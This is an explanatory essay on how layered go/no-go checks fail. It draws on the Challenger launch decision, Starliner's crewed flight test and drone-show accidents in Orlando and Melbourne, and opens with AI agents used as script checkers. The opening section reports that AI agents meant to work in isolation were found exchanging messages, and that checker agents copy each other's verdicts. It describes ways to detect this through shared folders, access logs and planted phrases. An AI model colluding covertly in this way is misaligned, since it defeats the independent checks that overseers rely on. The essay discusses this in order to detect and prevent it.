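When checkers must answer in turn, their order matters. Suppose two agents have tests that are right 70 percent of the time and a third has one that is right 90 percent of the time. If the best agent speaks first, the other two do best to copy its answer, and the gate passes 10 percent of faulty scripts. If the best agent speaks last, all three report what they found, and the gate passes 0.9 percent. The share of sound scripts that pass also drops, from 90 to 44 percent, because the two weak tests now count. Similarly, the Mishnah, a collection of Jewish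 law from about the year 200, has the most junior judges speak first in capital cases.

Varying the order at random gives up that advantage, but it lets the company measure how much its agents copy each other. If an agent passes 30 percent of faulty scripts when it answers first and 55 percent when it answers after two other agents have said "go", the difference is probably due to their answers. The comparison requires many faulty scripts, and some checks can't be reordered because one needs the other's output.

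Written reasons let a later checker examine the evidence instead of counting verdicts. An agent that reads "all 212 tables restored" can check the log, but one that reads only "go" has nothing to test. Wrong reasons can also persuade, however. Fanous and colleagues found that models were most likely to switch from a right answer to a wrong one when the contradiction came with citations. Checkers should therefore write their reasons before they see anyone else's. Written reasons also take longer to produce and read, which adds time between the check and the commit.

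Agents told to work separately may not do so, so a company has to verify the separation. METR reported in August 2026 that AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had been exchanging messages. Agents that share a writable folder, log or cache can pass verdicts through it, even if nobody intended it. The company can remove shared write access and search the access records for contact. It can also put a distinctive phrase in one agent's material and check whether it appears in another agent's report.

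## Launch reviews that let a danger through

The space shuttle Challenger lifted off on 28 January 1986 after four levels of review and a countdown that many people had the authority to stop. The evening before, engineers at the company that made the shuttle's boosters had advised against the launch. A seal in the right booster failed, and the shuttle broke up 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven people aboard. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) questioned the people involved and published much of their testimony, which shows where each warning stopped.

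### Four levels of review

The flight readiness review was a chain that began weeks before a launch. At Level IV, the contractors certified in writing that their parts of the shuttle were ready. At Level III, project managers at NASA's centres reviewed these certificates. Lawrence Mulloy, at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, was the project manager for the boosters. Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager in Houston, was at Level II, and Jesse Moore, the head of space flight at NASA headquarters, was at Level I.

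Challenger had passed all four levels of review by 15 January. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of its boosters, and hot gas had damaged O-rings on many earlier flights. Yet the Commission found no mention of this damage in the several inches of paper the review had produced.

After the coldest launch up to then, in January 1985, Mulloy took an 18-page analysis to a review at Marshall that included a warning that low temperatures made gas more likely to get past a seal. By the time the analysis reached Level I, it had shrunk to a single chart that listed the risk as acceptable and left out temperature.

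### The no-go that became a go

On 27 January, forecasters expected the temperature at the launch site to fall to the low twenties Fahrenheit (about −5°C) overnight. That evening, 34 people from Marshall and the booster company, Morton Thiokol, discussed the O-ring seals by telephone. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. Joseph Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, also said no.

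The NASA managers had reasonable grounds to question this limit. Gas had also got past seals on a flight at 75°F, and the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly admitted he could not quantify the added danger. No launch rule limited the temperature of the joints. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new criterion on the eve of a launch, which might keep NASA from flying until April. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

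Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately, and the Thiokol group stayed off the line for about half an hour. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept objecting, and according to Boisjoly no engineer spoke in favour of launching. Four managers then made the decision. One of them, Jerald Mason, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. At about 11 p.m. Kilminster read out a recommendation to launch. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, asked whether anybody disagreed, and nobody spoke.

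The combining rule failed here. The managers argued that an O-ring with a deep cut had still sealed in tests, but Thiokol had run those tests at ordinary temperatures, so the results were not evidence against the engineers' objection. Lund testified that Thiokol normally had to prove it was ready to fly, but that evening it had tried to prove the booster would fail. When it could not, it withdrew its no-go. A fail-closed gate would have treated the lack of proof as a reason to wait. Reinartz's question also let silence count as agreement, and Boisjoly said nobody had polled him.

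While Thiokol's group was off the line, Allan McDonald, its senior representative at the launch site, argued with Mulloy about the temperature range in the booster's specification, 40 to 90°F. Mulloy said this referred to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F. McDonald replied that such a large mass of propellant would cool by only a few degrees even after hours of extreme cold. A limit on the average therefore did little to protect the seals, which were near the outside.

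### What the top levels did not hear

Shortly before midnight, Mulloy told Aldrich by telephone that heavy seas were keeping the booster recovery ships from their station, but he did not mention the seals. He later testified that the seals were a Level III matter, that Level III had resolved it, and that no launch rule had been broken. At 5 a.m. he told Marshall's director about the seals, but the director was outside the launch decision chain. Moore, Aldrich and launch director Gene Thomas all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. Thomas said after the accident that he would not have launched if he had known.

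Another warning stopped at an even lower level of the organization. A few hours before the launch, an inspection crew looking for ice measured about 8°F (−13°C) near the bottom of the right booster and about 25°F on the left. No rule limited surface temperatures, so the crew did not report the readings.

Rockwell, the company that built the orbiter, worried that ice on the launch pad might break loose and hit the vehicle. Rocco Petrone, the head of its shuttle division, told his managers at the launch site to make sure NASA understood that Rockwell considered the launch unsafe. One of them, Robert Glaysher, testified that he had told NASA Rockwell could not assure that it was safe to fly. Aldrich remembered hearing that Rockwell would not give an unqualified go, but he also remembered that Glaysher had not asked him to stop the launch.

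The Commission found that Rockwell's recommendation was ambiguous and that the ice had not caused the accident. Still, by the time Petrone's no-go reached Aldrich, it was closer to an abstention, and Aldrich did not treat it as an obstacle. NASA later required every party in the poll for commercial rockets to state "go", a rule that would have forced Rockwell to give a clear answer.

### Two seals and one cause

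Each booster was a stack of steel segments. Each joint between segments had two O-rings, so that the second could seal the joint if the first failed. The designers expected the pressure at ignition to press the joint's metal parts together. In 1977, a test with pressurised water showed that the parts instead moved apart, by up to about a twentieth of an inch. This movement, called joint rotation, widened the gap that both rings had to fill.

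NASA's documents and managers then disagreed for years about whether the second ring was a backup:

| Date | What NASA or Thiokol recorded |
|---|---|
| November 1980 | NASA classes the joint as having a backup, but notes that nobody can verify it once pressure passes about 40 percent of the maximum |
| December 1982 | Marshall changes the classification: if the first ring leaks, the crew may die |
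| February 1985 | A flight readiness review accepts damage to the rings, partly because of "redundancy" |
| January 1986 | Thiokol's managers support the launch partly because the second ring will seal if the first does not |

Managers at Marshall believed that a joint would lose its backup, the second ring, only if its parts fit together unusually badly. Even then, they thought the second ring would work in the first moments after ignition. In August 1985, Thiokol estimated that the second ring would seal during the first 170 milliseconds, was less likely to seal between 170 and 330 milliseconds, and had only a slight chance of sealing after that.

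Cold could keep both rings from sealing. A cold ring is stiffer and takes longer to spring back into a widening gap. In Thiokol's tests, a ring at 100°F stayed in contact with the metal as the gap opened. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers ended the test. The Commission lists the joint temperature for Challenger's launch as 31°F. At that temperature, the first ring might seal too late or not at all. The second ring would be just as stiff, so it was a poor backup in the conditions where the first was most likely to fail.

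Testing the seals also seems to have led to damage. Technicians pumped air between the two rings to check for leaks, and the air could blow holes in the putty that shielded the rings from hot gas. Jets of gas then came through the holes during flight. According to the Commission's table, the joints that crews assembled at the launch site were damaged on one of the first nine flights and, after Thiokol raised the test pressure for those joints, on six of the next fifteen. Mulloy knew that the test could cause holes, but at lower pressures the putty could hide a ring that was not sealing.

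### How waivers emptied the written constraint

After a flight in April 1985, engineers found that the first ring in one joint had never sealed and that the second was also damaged. The first had lost 0.171 inches of rubber, more than the maximum of 0.090 that Thiokol had calculated. In July, Mulloy imposed a launch constraint, which formally meant that the shuttle could not fly until somebody solved the problem or gave sufficient reason to think it would not recur.

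Mulloy had imposed the constraint himself, and he then waived it for six flights in a row before Challenger without needing anyone above him to agree. He told the Commission that a constraint required him to show at each readiness review that the latest damage was still within what tests and experience had shown to be acceptable. But the Commission found neither the constraint nor the waivers in any review presentation, and Aldrich and Moore did not know about them.

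The problem was soon recorded as closed, though it was still unsolved. In December 1985, staff at Marshall asked Thiokol to close problems that had been open for a long time. Thiokol's Brian Russell listed 17 reasons for closing this one, although he belonged to a team that was still looking for a solution. When asked why, he said, "Because I was asked to do it." On 23 January 1986, five days before the launch, an entry in Marshall's tracking system described the problem as closed. Mulloy testified that the entry was a mistake, but the quality staff used that system to remind reviewers of open problems, so nobody reminded them of this one.

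The managers also misread the evidence on temperature. On the eve of the launch, they compared only the flights on which rings had been damaged. These had taken place at temperatures from 53 to 75°F and showed no clear pattern. When the Commission added the flights without damage, the pattern was obvious:

| Joint temperature | Flights | Flights with damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
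| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

If temperature made no difference, the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones only about once in 300 times. The increase in test pressure may explain part of this, because all four cold flights came after it. But of the fifteen flights after the increase, all four cold ones and two of the eleven warmer ones were damaged, which would happen by chance about once in 90 times. Challenger's joints were more than 20 degrees colder than those on any of these flights.

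### Normalised deviance

The Commission put much of the blame on managers. It concluded that Marshall tended to keep serious problems to itself, and that Thiokol's management had reversed its position to accommodate a major customer. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, the Commission's view was that the managers knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous, and so failed to prevent a predictable accident.

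In her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued instead that the managers had mostly followed NASA's rules and believed the risk was acceptable. When a flight came back with damage that the design did not allow for, the engineers analysed it and found reasons why the next flight could tolerate it. A safe return then seemed to confirm their analysis. Gradually, they came to judge new damage against the damage they had already accepted rather than against the original design, under which hot gas should not have touched the rings at all. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

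Vaughan and the Commission agree on many facts, including that NASA and Thiokol had come to accept the damage. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, compared the process to Russian roulette. The two accounts differ over why people accepted the damage. In Vaughan's account, a waiver was an ordinary way to record a known risk, and Mulloy followed the reporting rules when he did not tell Aldrich about the teleconference. The Commission considered the waivers a sacrifice of safety and Mulloy's silence a failure to communicate.

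The two explanations suggest different remedies. If lower levels withheld the danger, NASA could have required them to report every constraint and waiver to the top. If everyone had come to regard the damage as normal, senior managers might have read those reports and accepted the damage too. A briefing in August 1985 supports the second explanation. Thiokol and Marshall showed NASA headquarters the history of damaged seals and recommended that flights continue, and they did.

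Vaughan's account seems to fit those years better than the last evening, when Thiokol's engineers did not regard the cold as normal and said so. She attributes what followed partly to an engineering culture that expected numbers, which Boisjoly did not have. This is plausible, but it does not account for the failure to pass on a contractor's no-go. To protect against both problems, a gate should ensure that objections reach whoever makes the final decision and require each waiver to state the original limit beside the one now accepted.

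### Starliner

NASA investigated its own decisions again after the first crewed flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule. The capsule launched on 5 June 2024, carrying two astronauts to the International Space Station for a mission of eight to 14 days. After propulsion problems, the flight lasted 93 days, and NASA brought the capsule back without its crew.

In February 2026 NASA released a 311-page investigation report that classed Starliner's crewed flight test as a Type A mishap, the same category as the losses of Challenger and Columbia. The investigators identified hardware failures, gaps in qualification and cultural problems, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA, Boeing address findings from Starliner crewed flight test investigation* (2026). Qualification means testing whether a part can withstand flight conditions. When it has gaps, a checker can truthfully report that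 a part passed all its tests even though the tests did not cover what the part would have to do. Thiokol's seals had a similar gap, since nobody had shown that the complete joint would work at 31°F.

NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, wrote in a letter quoted in *NASA chief classifies Starliner flight as "Type A" mishap* that the most troubling failure was one of "decision-making and leadership" rather than a technical one. He pointed out in a NASA statement that although Boeing had built Starliner, NASA had accepted it and launched the astronauts. The next level of review still has to do its own check after a contractor certifies readiness.

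### Five hundred drones over Orlando

On 21 December 2024, Sky Elements prepared 500 small drones for a holiday show over Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida. The *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* from the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes the last minutes before take-off. About five drones were not accepting the launch data. The crew worked on the wireless connection and had all 500 on the network about five minutes before the show. They then restarted the whole fleet. All but two drones showed green, so the crew removed the other two and began the countdown.

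The drones failed to rise in even layers. As they moved into their first picture, some collided and fell. One hit a seven-year-old boy in the face and chest, and he needed open-heart surgery.

The crew had never sent the file with the final flight paths, and the show was also in the wrong position. WFTV's *NTSB* (2026), a local news report on the agency's final findings, states that somebody had entered an incorrect centre point in the software. The flight area was 59 feet (18 metres) out of place, closer to the spectators, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026).

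The chain failed at the criterion, because a drone could show green without having its final flight path and without anyone having compared the show's position with the approved plan. Removing the two drones that did not show green was sensible protection against faults in single drones. But the missing file and the wrong centre point affected the whole fleet, so 498 green signals were no better evidence against these faults than one.

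The last safeguard was a geofence, a virtual fence meant to keep stray drones away from people. The error in the show's position had moved this fence closer to the audience too. The pilot had also failed to update the fence, and its setting of 5 metres, instead of the company's standard 1 metre, reduced the safety area further. The drone that hit the boy reached 66 miles per hour on its way down and was travelling at about 45 when it struck him.

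The commit step also had a weakness. The uneven take-off was a visible sign of trouble, but the pilot had no quick and safe way to stop hundreds of drones in the air. He lost control of 43 and let the others finish the show because he thought intervening could create further hazards, and by then he may have been right. It would probably be safer to have the drones hover over the water first while a program compares their positions with the plan, and to let them move on only if the positions match.

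The pilot had flown about 300 shows. He told investigators that another five or ten minutes and one more run through his checklist might have made the difference. Sky Elements now requires two certified pilots, signed checklists, locked flight settings and independent verification of the show's parameters. Independent verification addresses the fault most directly, provided that the second person checks the parameters against the approved plan and doesn't just repeat the first person's entries.

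A drone swarm accident at Docklands in Melbourne shows a different problem, a failure to pass on a warning. *Docklands drone swarm accident highlights importance of system knowledge, active alerting*, from Australia's transport safety investigator, the ATSB, reports that the drones' control software did not actively alert the pilot when the wind exceeded the limit. The software had evidence of this, but the pilot had to find it. The operator also had no system to ensure that every pilot could use all the software's features.

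### A launch that the gate held

The same gate had worked the day before Challenger's last flight. At 12:36 p.m. on 27 January, the mission management team called off that day's launch because of strong crosswinds at the launch site. If something had gone wrong soon after lift-off, the crew might have had to glide back to the runway there, and a crosswind would have made landing more dangerous, so the no-go was right whether or not the crew would have needed the runway. The team could measure the wind, knew what it meant for the flight, and had the authority to stop the launch.

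The delay, however, moved the launch to a colder day. Within about half an hour of the decision, the managers asked everyone concerned whether they could launch the next morning, and nobody reported a problem with the boosters. At 2 p.m. they discussed the freezing forecast, but mainly its effect on launch pad equipment such as water pipes. A gate that postpones an action should therefore check which conditions the delay will change, as well as whether the original problem has gone away.

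Investigators may spend months on a fatal launch, while a launch called off because of wind gets a few lines in a report. Judging gates from accident reports alone repeats the Challenger managers' mistake of looking only at flights with damaged seals, and it cannot show how often gates fail. Correct no-gos can also be hard to recognise afterwards. Starliner's safe landing without its crew does not prove that NASA should have let them travel in it.
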